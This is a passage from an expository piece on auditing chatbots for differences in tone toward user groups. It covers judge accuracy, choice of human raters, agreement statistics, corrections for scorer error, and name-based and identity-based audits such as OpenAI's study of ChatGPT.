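Gemini-3-Pro's score with one recording dropped to 55.2% without the instruction to attend to emotion. The same pattern held when the researchers replaced the synthetic voices with recordings of human speakers. Five human listeners scored between 62% and 100% on a sample of the task with one recording, so some items were hard for people too.

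To find the source of the judges' errors, Miller and colleagues also asked them to name the emotion and, separately, to choose a reply after reading a written description of the emotion. GPT-4o often failed to recognise the emotion. Gemini-3-Pro chose the wrong reply to the recording 26% of the time even on items where it passed both tests. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated, every judge scored close to 50% with one recording, while human listeners scored 88% to 92%.

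The experiment tests whether a judge can pick the reply that suits the user's voice. A tone audit requires the judge to identify the tone of voice in the reply itself, which may be easier or harder. If accuracy were similar, most of a tone gap would disappear from the results. Suppose a chatbot sounds friendly in 60% of its replies to one group and 40% of its replies to another. A judge that classifies each reply as friendly or cold, with equal accuracy on both, will report the 20-point difference multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). That gives about 16 points at 91% accuracy, 6 at 65.3%, and only 1.5 at 53.8%. Before using an audio judge, an auditor should record the same sentences in a friendly voice and a bored one and check that the judge can tell which is which when given one recording at a time.

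## Human ratings and scorer errors that differ by group

An auditor checks a tone scorer against people's judgements. People disagree about what is condescending, so the result depends on whether the auditor asks a general panel of raters, members of the group the chatbot was addressing, or the users who received the replies.

### Choosing the raters

A general panel shows how a reply comes across to a typical reader. It is easy to recruit, and its members can read replies to both groups of users without knowing which group each reply went to. But its average rating can hide disagreement between groups of raters. If older raters give a remark 4 out of 5 for condescension and younger raters give it 2, an evenly mixed panel averages 3, a score neither group gave. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with averages of this kind.

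There is only thin evidence that raters from a user's own group understand that user better than other raters do. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked outsiders to label the same posts. Raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an F1 score of 0.32, while raters who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Language models did better than either group, at 0.40. A small pilot in *AttuneBench* (2026) at first suggested that raters make much better predictions about people of their own gender, with a correlation of 0.78, but the effect collapsed when a third rater joined. Both studies tested how well raters judged a person's feelings rather than the tone of a reply.

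A better reason to use raters from the user's group is that the auditor may want to measure that group's opinion. For example, an auditor can directly measure whether people in their seventies find "Good for you for learning about this!" patronising by having people of that age rate it.

Only users can say whether they felt talked down to. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) cites research in which patients and clinicians often rated the clinicians' empathy differently. But users normally see only the replies they get, so their ratings can show that a reply gave offence but not that another group got a better one. A user named Lakisha, for example, doesn't know that a user named Emily got a firmer answer. Her rating will probably also depend on whether the advice helped.

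It is also a mistake to have each group rate only its own replies and then subtract the averages, because the groups may use the scale differently. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a study of replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder, found that non-White participants rated Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies 3.81 out of 5 for empathy on average, while White participants rated them 3.53. If that difference is real, a chatbot that wrote identical replies to both groups would appear to have a tone gap of 0.28. The auditor can avoid this by having both groups score both sets of replies and reporting a separate tone gap for each group of raters.

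### Evidence that raters differ

The difference in BN and colleagues' study was not statistically significant. Non-White participants also gave higher ratings to several other models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same 40 or so people rated every model and a few generous raters would raise every average.

Some differences by age and education were statistically significant, but men and women gave almost the same ratings. Participants over 60 gave Llama 3.2 3B an average of 3.66, and younger participants gave it 3.51 (t = 2.89, d = 0.16). But if each of the 116 participants counts once, an effect of that size gives a *t* of at most about 0.9. The test apparently treated repeated ratings by one person as independent, so the p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence for an age difference.

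The study's quality checks may also have removed real disagreement. BN and colleagues screened participants partly on whether their ratings matched those of a language model. Someone who honestly found replies cold that the model rated highly could have failed this check.

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analyses more than 1,300 comparisons between replies that nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave to emotional dilemmas. Participants chose the better reply, so their preferences reflect the advice as well as the tone. The ranking of Qwen1.5-110B differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, but there were only 26 Americans, compared with 181 British participants. If everyone made a similar number of comparisons, the Americans made about 20 for each model. A win rate based on 20 comparisons has a standard error of about 11 percentage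 points, which is enough to reorder similar models by chance. Wang and colleagues also link the difference to greater empathy among the British participants, but the Americans have the higher empathy scores in the paper's table.

Their comparison by empathy level divides the participants more evenly. People who scored above the median on an empathy questionnaire ranked LLaMA-3-70B first or second, though it came fifth overall. Participants called it emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, but it used the fewest emotional words of the nine models, so an audit based only on a word list would have rated it the coldest.

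Politeness is closer to what a tone audit measures. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) reanalysed ratings of how polite statements would be in an email from a colleague and how offensive comments would be on Reddit. Both ratings varied significantly with the rater's gender, age and education. Two people aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the maximum score for offensiveness, while most raters aged 45 and over gave it the minimum.

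### What low agreement means

The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how it allows for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 100 of 1,000 replies as condescending, and 50 of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 90% of the replies, the 50 that both flagged and the 850 that neither did. This figure is high mainly because condescension is rare. Two raters who each flagged a tenth of the replies at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

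A low kappa can result from either careless rating or a real difference in perception. Suppose that, among 100 replies, 10 are openly rude and 30 contain praise like "Good for you". All the younger raters flag only the 10 rude replies, while all the older raters also flag the 30 with praise. Kappa is 1 within each age group. Between a younger and an older rater, agreement is 70%, chance agreement is 58%, and kappa is 0.29. An auditor who discarded these ratings as unreliable would miss the main finding, that the two age groups perceive the praise differently.

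The auditor can tell whether a low kappa between groups comes from noise or a difference in perception by calculating agreement within and between groups, and by asking people to rate some replies twice. Raters who contradict themselves are adding noise. If raters are consistent and agree with others in their group, the low kappa reflects a difference in perception. Correlations don't show some of these differences, since two groups' scores can correlate perfectly even if one group always scores a point higher.

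Training annotators can raise their agreement without making their ratings more valid. For *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, two annotators met after each of three practice rounds to align their labels. Aligning the labels makes them more consistent, but if patients disagree among themselves, it may also remove that disagreement from the labels.

A very high kappa has limits too. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and a human annotator sorted 720 cases into "equal", "privileged" and "marginalized", with a kappa of 0.978. Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements, so the full table of them is more useful. It shows a small lean, with Claude labeling 78 cases "marginalized" and the human labeling 73. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and knew its hypotheses, so the result shows agreement with one informed person.

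### How an accurate scorer creates a false gap

Suppose the auditor has settled on a group of raters and treats their verdicts as correct. A scorer can match those verdicts on most replies and still produce a misleading tone gap if it makes different errors for different groups. In this invented case, the chatbot treats both groups equally:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are condescending | 10% | 10% |
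| Condescending replies that the scorer flags | 80% | 80% |
| Other replies that the scorer flags | 5% | 10% |
| All replies that the scorer flags | 12.5% | 17% |

Suppose 10% of the replies to each group are condescending, and the scorer correctly flags 80% of them, which is 8% of all replies. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies to group A and 10% of the other replies to group B, which adds 4.5 points for group A and 9 for group B. The scorer then flags 12.5% of replies to group A and 17% of replies to group B, a gap of 4.5 points where none exists. The error rates could differ this way if the chatbot often quotes group B's dialect and the dialect triggers wrong flags.

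The scorer's overall accuracy is 91%, only one percentage point higher than that of a scorer that never flagged anything, because only 10% of the replies are condescending. Overall accuracy also combines the two groups, so it doesn't show that the errors differ between them.

If the auditor knows the error rates, the correction is simple. Let θ be the true rate of condescension, *t* the true-positive rate (the share of condescending replies the scorer flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of other replies it flags). The observed rate *p* is then

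p = θt + (1 − θ)f

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

For group A, this is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. For group B, it is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, so the false gap disappears. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to adjust disease rates for errors in screening tests.

Scorer errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose 10% of replies to group A and 15% of replies to group B are condescending, and the scorer wrongly flags 5% of the non-condescending replies to each group. It catches 80% of the condescending replies to A but only 55% of those to B, perhaps because the chatbot condescends to B through friendly praise. The scorer then flags 12.5% of the replies to each group (for B, 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.05). Correcting for each group's error rates recovers the true rates of 10% and 15%.

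If a scorer has the same error rates for both groups, its errors can't create a gap between them, but they shrink a real one, as with the audio judges. The measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, where *t* is the scorer's true positive rate and *f* is its false positive rate. If *t* is 80% and *f* is 5%, the measured gap is 0.75 times the real one.

Mistakes about who belongs to which group cause a separate problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains that when researchers guess people's groups from their names, each guessed group includes members of other groups, which shrinks the measured differences between groups. With more than two groups and some names left unclassified, the bias can shrink or exaggerate those differences. A paired audit avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the identity cue, but a study of real users' chats might not avoid it.

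### Labelling a subsample

Auditors have to estimate the error rates. The scorer rates every reply, and people label a random sample of each group's replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives estimates of *t* and *f* for each group.

The sample must include replies that the scorer didn't flag, even though condescension is rare and most labels will be "no". Checking only flagged replies removes false alarms but can't reveal the condescension that the scorer missed. In the hidden-gap example, the estimated rates would be 8% for group A and 8.25% for group B, when the true rates are 10% and 15%.

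Labelling also adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here *n* is the number of replies the scorer rated, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers that people labelled condescending and not condescending. Increasing *n* is easy but reduces only the first term. Because of the division by (t − f)², a poor scorer increases all the uncertainty.

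Suppose that, in the false-gap case, the scorer rates 10,000 replies to each group and people label 200 per group, about 20 of them condescending. The table gives the estimated gap and its approximate 95% margin of error, assuming each estimate equals its expected value.

| Method | Estimated gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 4.5 ± 1.0 |
| Corrected for error rates | 0 ± 7.7 |
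| Human labels alone | 0 ± 5.9 |
| Human labels adjusted by the scorer | 0 ± 4.6 |

Using the scorer alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is the only method that gives the wrong answer. Correcting the scorer with its error rates gives the right answer, but with a wider interval than counting the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested met those conditions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Their example in which about 200 labels give an interval shorter than 10 points is also favourable, because the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

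### Getting more from the labels

The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. For each group:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (scorer's rate in all replies − scorer's rate in the sample)

If the scorer flags 15% of the labelled sample but 12.5% of all replies, the sample probably contains more condescension than the full set by chance, so the method lowers the human rate a little. The weight λ on this correction depends on how well the scorer tracks the human labels. Here the best values are about 0.62 for group A and 0.45 for group B. If the scorer did not track the labels at all, λ would be near zero and the estimate would rest on the human labels alone.

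This method needs about 1,100 labels per group to reduce the margin of error to 2 points, compared with about 1,700 with human labels alone. The saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the phrase "automatic audit".

The same idea works for ratings from 1 to 5. The simplest version calculates the average of the human rating minus the automatic rating in each group's sample, then adds it to that group's automatic average. If the scorer overrates warmth by 0.3 points for group A and 0.1 for group B, the correction removes the false gap of 0.2.

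Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction stays valid when the true rate changes between the labelled sample and the full audit, as long as the scorer's error rates stay the same. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs labels from the replies under audit. Even so, last year's labels may not work for this year's chatbot, because the new chatbot may condescend in ways that the scorer catches less often. An auditor couldn't detect that change from the old labels.

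### Why each group needs its own labels

Pooling the two groups' labels would halve the work, but it can make the false gap larger. In the example, the pooled false-positive rate would be 7.5%. Using it for both groups gives corrected rates of 6.9% for A and 13.1% for B, a gap of 6.2 points instead of the original 4.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a comparison of two language models' accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to comparing two user groups. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but ratings from a judge model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval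 included the true value but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting *t* − *f*, known as Youden's J, for each model, along with the difference between the two values. On the biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which means the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. That difference was a clear warning against using a shared correction. On the maths questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

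A tone auditor should therefore also compare the true-positive and false-positive rates separately. In the false-gap case, J is 0.75 for group A and 0.70 for group B, a difference that an auditor with 200 labels per group would almost certainly miss. If the scorer caught 85% of the condescending replies to B instead of 80%, J would be the same for both groups, but the false gap would grow to 5 points.

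*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's probabilities wherever the judge's errors follow a pattern in the replies. This could catch errors related to dialect without the auditor having to list every dialect. But the method handles only comparisons between two replies, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups.

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, error rates calculated from imperfect labels measure agreement with the annotator. If the annotators are too quick to see condescension in replies to group B, the correction will reproduce their bias.

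Mehrotra and colleagues estimate a separate average for each group of raters, which avoids choosing a single standard. They also collect more of their human labels from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. When its prompt included labelled examples, GPT-5.2's estimate of how raters aged 50 and over judge politeness was off by 16.3 percentage points. Adding randomly chosen human labels cut the error to 13.6 points, and collecting more of the labels from that age group cut it to 11.2. These last two estimates used only about 9 and 12 labels from older raters, respectively. Across all ages, random sampling did slightly better, with an average error of 6.4 points against 7.1.

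For offensiveness, the same methods reduced the error for older raters from more than 24 points to between 5 and 6. Telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a person of that age instead gave an error of 28.4 points.

An auditor who wants to know how two groups of raters perceive a tone gap needs each group to label replies to both groups of users. With 1,100 labels for each of the four combinations of rater group and user group, the audit needs 4,400 labels.

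## Audits that change the user's name or stated identity

An audit can signal a user's identity most simply with a first name or a plain statement such as "I am an older immigrant". Both leave the request unchanged, so they suit a paired audit. Chatbots often have a user's name, though it is only a weak hint of identity. Such a statement is a strong hint, but few users give one.

### What names and statements convey

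A first name usually indicates gender. It can also suggest ethnicity, age, religion and social class, though less reliably, and language models pick up on these hints. Eloundou and colleagues published a pair of ChatGPT replies to the request "RRSO is what". The reply to Stephanie described an operation that removes the ovaries and fallopian tubes to prevent cancer. The reply to Robert listed three other meanings, starting with "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". A single pair can differ by chance, but this one illustrates how a model might use a name to interpret an ambiguous question.

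Eloundou and colleagues used one list of names to study gender and another to study race. The gender list had the 15 female and 15 male names given to the most babies in the United States from 1960 to 2023, such as Jennifer and Michael. More than 98% of the people with each name were of one gender. The race list had 320 names from earlier research on job recommendations, 40 for each combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

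Some names on the second list have other associations. The Black women's names include Kenya, Queen and Precious, and the Asian women's include An, In and My, all of which are also ordinary words or places. Khadijah, another of the Black women's names, suggests that the user is Muslim. Asked for a couplet, ChatGPT wrote about friendship for Meredith and about bananas for Chiquita. On a scale where 1 is a harmful stereotype about Black users, GPT-4o rated this pair 0.98 and human raters rated it 0.40. But Chiquita is also a brand of bananas, which explains the couplet better than the user's race does.

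An auditor can limit this problem by using many names and reporting the results for each. If a gap disappears when the auditor drops two or three names, it probably reflects those names more than the group. Associations that most of the names share are harder to remove. If the Black-sounding names on a list also sound poorer than the White-sounding ones, even a very large audit can't separate the effects of race and class.

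Name audits also cover only people with distinctive names. Many Black Americans have names like Emily or Michael, which give a chatbot no hint of their race.

A stated identity doesn't have to be inferred, and it can include traits that no first name conveys, such as a disability. But the model may reasonably treat it as part of the request. Someone who mentions being an older immigrant before asking about promotion might want advice for older immigrants, so a different answer isn't necessarily unfair. A stored note that the user's name is Lakisha gives the model much less reason to change its reply.

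### How a name reaches the model

Users sometimes include their names in a message, for example when they paste in a résumé. Chatbots can also store names. Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. ChatGPT has a memory feature that saves details from earlier chats, and in 2024 the most common entry was the user's name. ChatGPT users can also fill in a profile, called custom instructions, which the model receives at the start of every chat.

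The guidance a model gets on how to use a name depends on whether the name is in a stored profile or in the request itself. In the message that accompanies custom instructions, OpenAI told its models that the profile is "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that they should acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it. An auditor who writes "My name is Lakisha" in the request gives no such guidance, so the name may have more influence there than in a stored profile.

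### OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues' October 2024 study is the most thorough of the audits discussed here. They started from the first messages of English chats by ChatGPT Plus subscribers from late 2023 to 9 January 2024. GPT-4o sorted the messages into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The final collection had 1.1 million prompts. Because only about 30% of chats fitted any of the tasks, the researchers also randomly sampled 100,000 prompts from all chats. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini.

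Most earlier work on bias used invented decisions about third parties, such as whether to approve a loan. To find out how similar these are to real chats, Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 decision prompts with 18,900 chat prompts and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by meaning. The clusters were a 99.7% match for the two sources. This is a good reason not to assume that results about job applicants apply to people asking for career advice, though it doesn't prove that names affect the two kinds of request differently.

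The study examined tone in two ways, both on GPT-4o mini. In one, GPT-4o rated the replies to the 100,000 random prompts from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, one of which was tone and politeness. The differences in ratings between female and male names were all below 0.1%, and the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. None was statistically significant.

The other method looks for recurring differences that nobody specified in advance. It has four steps:

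1. GPT-4o receives seven requests at a time, each with one reply from each group. The prompt presents the groups as "Model A" and "Model B", and asks for differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each.
2. After many rounds, GPT-4o merges duplicates and turns each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
3. GPT-4o answers each question for every pair of replies, in both orders. It can also answer that the difference isn't clear, which counts as half a vote for each group.
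4. The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions.

The method hides the groups from GPT-4o, and it can find differences that a fixed list of tone words would miss.

Across all chats, GPT-4o's picks on four traits were close to an even split between the female and male names. It judged that the reply to the female name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, was more concise in 51.3%, and was more positive and encouraging in 50.3%. It judged that the reply to the male name included more specific examples in 51.3%.

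The researchers also ran the method separately on different tasks, with up to 20,000 prompts for each. For six of these tasks, the table gives one difference in each direction, with the share of pairs in which GPT-4o picked that group's reply.

| Request | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | More personable (52.1%) | More detailed (51.7%) |
| Performance review | Simpler format (51.3%) | More formal tone (52.4%) |
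| Company information | More conversational tone (50.8%) | More formal tone (52.7%) |
| Review of a legal document | Less formal, more conversational (52.4%) | More complex language (51.3%) |
| Information and links | Warmer, more conversational tone (50.9%) | More formal (52.6%) |
| Restaurant recommendations | More emotive expressions (52.5%) | Fewer superlatives (51.6%) |

Replies to female names were fairly consistently slightly more conversational, and replies to male names slightly more formal, in tasks as different as legal review and company research. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but the same judge assessed every task and may tend to rate detailed replies as formal. Replies to male names were also longer or more detailed in several tasks, so the differences in tone came with differences in content.

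GPT-4o could probably also guess the user's gender from some of the replies. In performance reviews, for example, it found that replies to women more often contained "her" or "she", so disguising the groups may not have been enough to prevent bias.

Differences by race were smaller. Compared with replies to White names, GPT-4o picked the reply to the Asian name as more formal in 50.9% of pairs and the reply to the Hispanic name in 50.6%. No difference between Black and White names was statistically significant. But GPT-4o agreed with people less on race than on gender, so the lack of a significant difference is only modest evidence that ChatGPT used the same tone with both groups.

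The prompts are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study exactly. The results also cover only English, two genders and four racial groups.

### How the ratings can be equal when the comparisons differ

The ratings and the comparisons seem to conflict because GPT-4o judged different things in each. For the ratings, it assessed whether a reply was polite, friendly and appropriate, so a formal reply and a conversational one could both get a 5. None of the nine criteria concerns simplicity itself. The closest is clarity, which requires appropriate language without unnecessary jargon, and both simple and technical replies can meet it.

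The comparisons can also detect differences too small to show in the ratings. A share of 50.3% for encouragement means the woman's reply won more often than the man's, by 0.6 percentage points. If each extra win were worth half a point on the rating scale, the average ratings would differ by 0.003 points, or 0.06% of the maximum score of 5. This is consistent with the differences of less than 0.1% that the study found.

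The same arithmetic shows why small audits can't find differences like these. An auditor can score each pair 1 if the judge picks the woman's reply, 0 if it picks the man's, and 0.5 for a tie. For simpler language, the average was 0.521, which is 0.021 above an even split. The standard deviation of such scores is at most about 0.5, so the effect size *d* is at least 0.021/0.5 = 0.042. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the audit needs

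n = 7.84 / 0.042² ≈ 4,400 pairs

Ties reduce the standard deviation, so fewer pairs are needed. If the judge called half of the pairs ties, about 2,200 pairs would be enough. An audit the size of the career-advice audit, with 30 requests and one pair for each, would detect a difference this small only about 6% of the time, compared with a false-positive rate of 5% when there is no difference.

Detecting the 50.3% share would take about 218,000 pairs if there were no ties. Eloundou and colleagues detected it with 100,000 prompts, probably because many pairs were ties and they used two names per group.

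An audit can detect a difference too small for users to notice. GPT-4o's judgments of which reply used simpler language correlated only moderately with people's, and Eloundou and colleagues expect human judgments to be even closer to 50%. Even at GPT-4o's rate of 52.1%, a woman who could compare her replies with a man's would find hers simpler in about 52 of 100 cases and his simpler in 48, if ties are split equally.

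### Memory, stated identities and reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also tested whether the way the model receives the name matters, but they measured harmful stereotypes, not tone. For female and male names, the net rate of these stereotypes was below 0.1% of random chats for every model. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about 2.15 times as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 2.32). The tasks with the most stereotypes were largely the same in both cases, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 66 tasks. A likely reason for the lower rates with custom instructions is that they come with guidance to treat the user's profile as irrelevant to nearly all requests, which should make the model use the name less.

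OpenAI published the message that accompanies custom instructions so that others could reproduce them through its programming interface, but in 2024 outside auditors could not reproduce memory exactly. If differences in tone follow the same pattern as stereotypes, an outside auditor using custom instructions would have found only about half the gap that users with memory experienced.

Eloundou and colleagues also ran a smaller test of stated identities on 12 tasks, comparing replies to users whose profile said "I'm a woman. I live in Canada" with replies to users whose profile said only "I live in Canada". Stereotype rates were lower than in the test with names, but the tasks with the highest rates were nearly the same (correlation 0.98).

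Models may be more careful when a user states her gender openly, but the two tests are hard to compare because they used different comparison groups and gave the judge different tasks. The name test compared women with men, while the statement test compared women with users of unstated gender. If the model's treatment of users of unstated gender is halfway between its treatment of women and men, the statement test will show half the difference even when the cue is just as strong. In the name test, the judge had to match the two replies to a woman and a man, but in the statement test it only had to say whether either reply represented a harmful stereotype about women. A profile reading "I'm a man. I live in Canada" would have made the comparison fairer.

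Six other statements in the same test covered religion, disability and non-binary gender. Stereotypes about religion appeared mostly in stories. Stereotypes were generally rare for users who mentioned a hearing or visual impairment, but they were more common in career advice, where a condescending tone would also do particular harm.

Training affected the rates much more than the route did. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage on tasks selected for showing bias. The finished models produced harmful stereotypes at about a fifth of the earlier rate (slope 0.21, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.24). Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa and a ratio involving chromosomes for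 a user named Anthony. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

Reinforcement learning may not shrink tone gaps by the same factor. A model that stops inventing facts about infants may still greet a user named Melissa more warmly than one named Anthony, especially if the people rating its replies liked the warmth.

### Empathy toward Black posters

A cold reply does more harm to someone asking for emotional support than to someone asking for a restaurant recommendation. Gabriel and colleagues report that GPT-4's replies were less empathetic toward Black people seeking mental-health support than toward others. Only one of their two tests kept the request the same.

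The paired test used 11 Reddit posts that gave GPT-4 no clue to the poster's identity. Researchers then added an identity to each post, either as a statement ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or as a hint, such as a mention of "my natural hair". GPT-4 and paid crowd workers replied to each version, and classifiers scored the replies for three parts of empathy, each from 0 to 2. The table shows the published overall scores, averaged across genders and both kinds of cue.

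| Who replied | Black identity | White identity | No identity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Crowd workers | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

GPT-4's score is about 1% lower for Black users. For emotional reactions, the part of the score closest to warmth, the averages are 1.34 and 1.36. The crowd workers' replies differ much more, by about 11%. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is less affected by these cues than people are. With only 11 posts, though, an effect had to be about *d* = 0.84 or larger for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

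The result in the paper's abstract comes from the other test, which used different posts for each group. GPT-4 guessed the race of Reddit users from their writing, and the researchers compared replies to 253 posts by people it took to be Black, 58 by people it took to be Asian, 47 by people it took to be White and 520 by people whose race it couldn't guess. Replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than replies to White posters or posters of unknown race, depending on the instructions and the measure (the abstract gives 2% to 13%). Replies to Asian posters scored 5% to 17% lower.

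These differences could come from the posts. GPT-4 could identify someone as Black only from clues in the post, such as a reference to racism or to a hairstyle, and a post about racism may call for a different reply from a post about exams. Some of the Reddit forums were specifically for Black users. Black posters also got an average of 17 replies from other Reddit users, and White posters fewer than 6, which suggests the two groups wrote in different places or about different things.

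Replies from other Reddit users show a similar gap, with average empathy scores of 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White posters. GPT-4 and Reddit users may share a bias, or the Black posters' problems may tend to draw practical advice, which the classifiers don't count as empathy. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Because the paired test found almost no difference in GPT-4's replies, this test is weak evidence that GPT-4 treats Black users more coldly because of their race.

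Gabriel and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by changing GPT-4's instructions. When they told it not to use information about race, gender or age, it still showed less emotional warmth toward Black posters than toward White ones (p < 0.02). When they told it to use this information, no difference between racial groups was significant. They recommend such instructions to reduce bias. But the comparison included 47 White posters, few enough to miss a real gap, and the same instructions didn't reliably work with GPT-3.5 or Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental-health data.

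Goel and colleagues (2026) added "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to the same 654 posts, which is a much better design for this question.

### A test of 315 user identities

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 315 user identities in April and May 2025. The identities combined six age groups, four genders and eight cultural regions, and each attribute could also be missing (7 × 5 × 9 = 315).

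In each of Malik and colleagues' conversations, the user first stated an identity, in wording such as "I am a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender", followed by "Who am I?" The user then described an emotional experience. Malik and colleagues took 300 such descriptions, averaging 20 words, from a survey published in 1994. They scored each reply with EPITOME, the scheme that Gabriel and colleagues also used, and subtracted the score of the reply to a user who hadn't stated the attribute.

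The table shows how far the scores of Llama 3 70B moved, from the largest decrease to the largest increase.

| Attribute | Stated alone | Combined with the other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.21 to +0.18 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Gender | −0.61 to +0.13 | −0.51 to +0.18 |
| Culture | −0.07 to +0.07 | +0.01 to +0.11 |

These ranges presumably come from averaging the three parts of the score, because stating an age of 55 or over reduced exploration by 0.67, which is outside the range for age. A decrease of 0.61 is almost a third of the scale and far larger than anything in the paired test by Gabriel and colleagues.

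The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Malik and colleagues asked the models to reply "based on my description and identity", and told them that an appropriate response takes the speaker into account. A model that gives everyone the same reply has ignored these instructions. The study therefore shows how models adapt when asked to, and they may behave very differently when a user mentions an identity in passing.

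Llama's word choices support this explanation. The model used "dude" and "mate" more often with male users, "cool" with users under 18, and "filial" and "piety" with users from Confucian cultures. A 16-year-old might like "cool" or find it embarrassing, and the empathy score doesn't measure which. A reply about filial piety goes further because it relies on an assumption about what the user values.

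The effects are also hard to interpret as bias because the comparison is with users who stated no identity. GPT-4o mini's empathy scores fell for nearly every identity. If stating any identity lowers the score by 0.3, and one particular identity lowers it by 0.4, that group differs from the others by only 0.1. A placebo such as "I am a left-handed person" would have shown how much of the change comes from the odd opening message.

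When users stated only one attribute, all four models gave users from Confucian cultures lower empathy scores than users with any other attribute. But in Llama's replies, no culture lowered the score on average when users also stated their age and gender. An audit that tests attributes one at a time may therefore not predict how a model treats someone who mentions several.

Malik and colleagues call these user identities "personas", a word other studies use for identities the model is told to adopt. In the October 2026 preprint *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender. They then showed each model a news headline and had it choose labels for its reaction, such as "calm", "neutral" or "angry".

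In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the Black persona had more negative reactions. The result concerns how the models imagine Black people reacting to news. No user in the experiment had an identity, and the models wrote labels instead of replies, so the paper contains no evidence on how a chatbot talks to Black users, despite the words "emotional tone" in its title.

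### Inserted profiles and real users

Most of these audits give a model only one fact about the user. Real users may have months of stored chats about their work, health and families, and a name could matter less among those other details. Alternatively, a chatbot might infer a user's identity from those details even if the user has never stated it.

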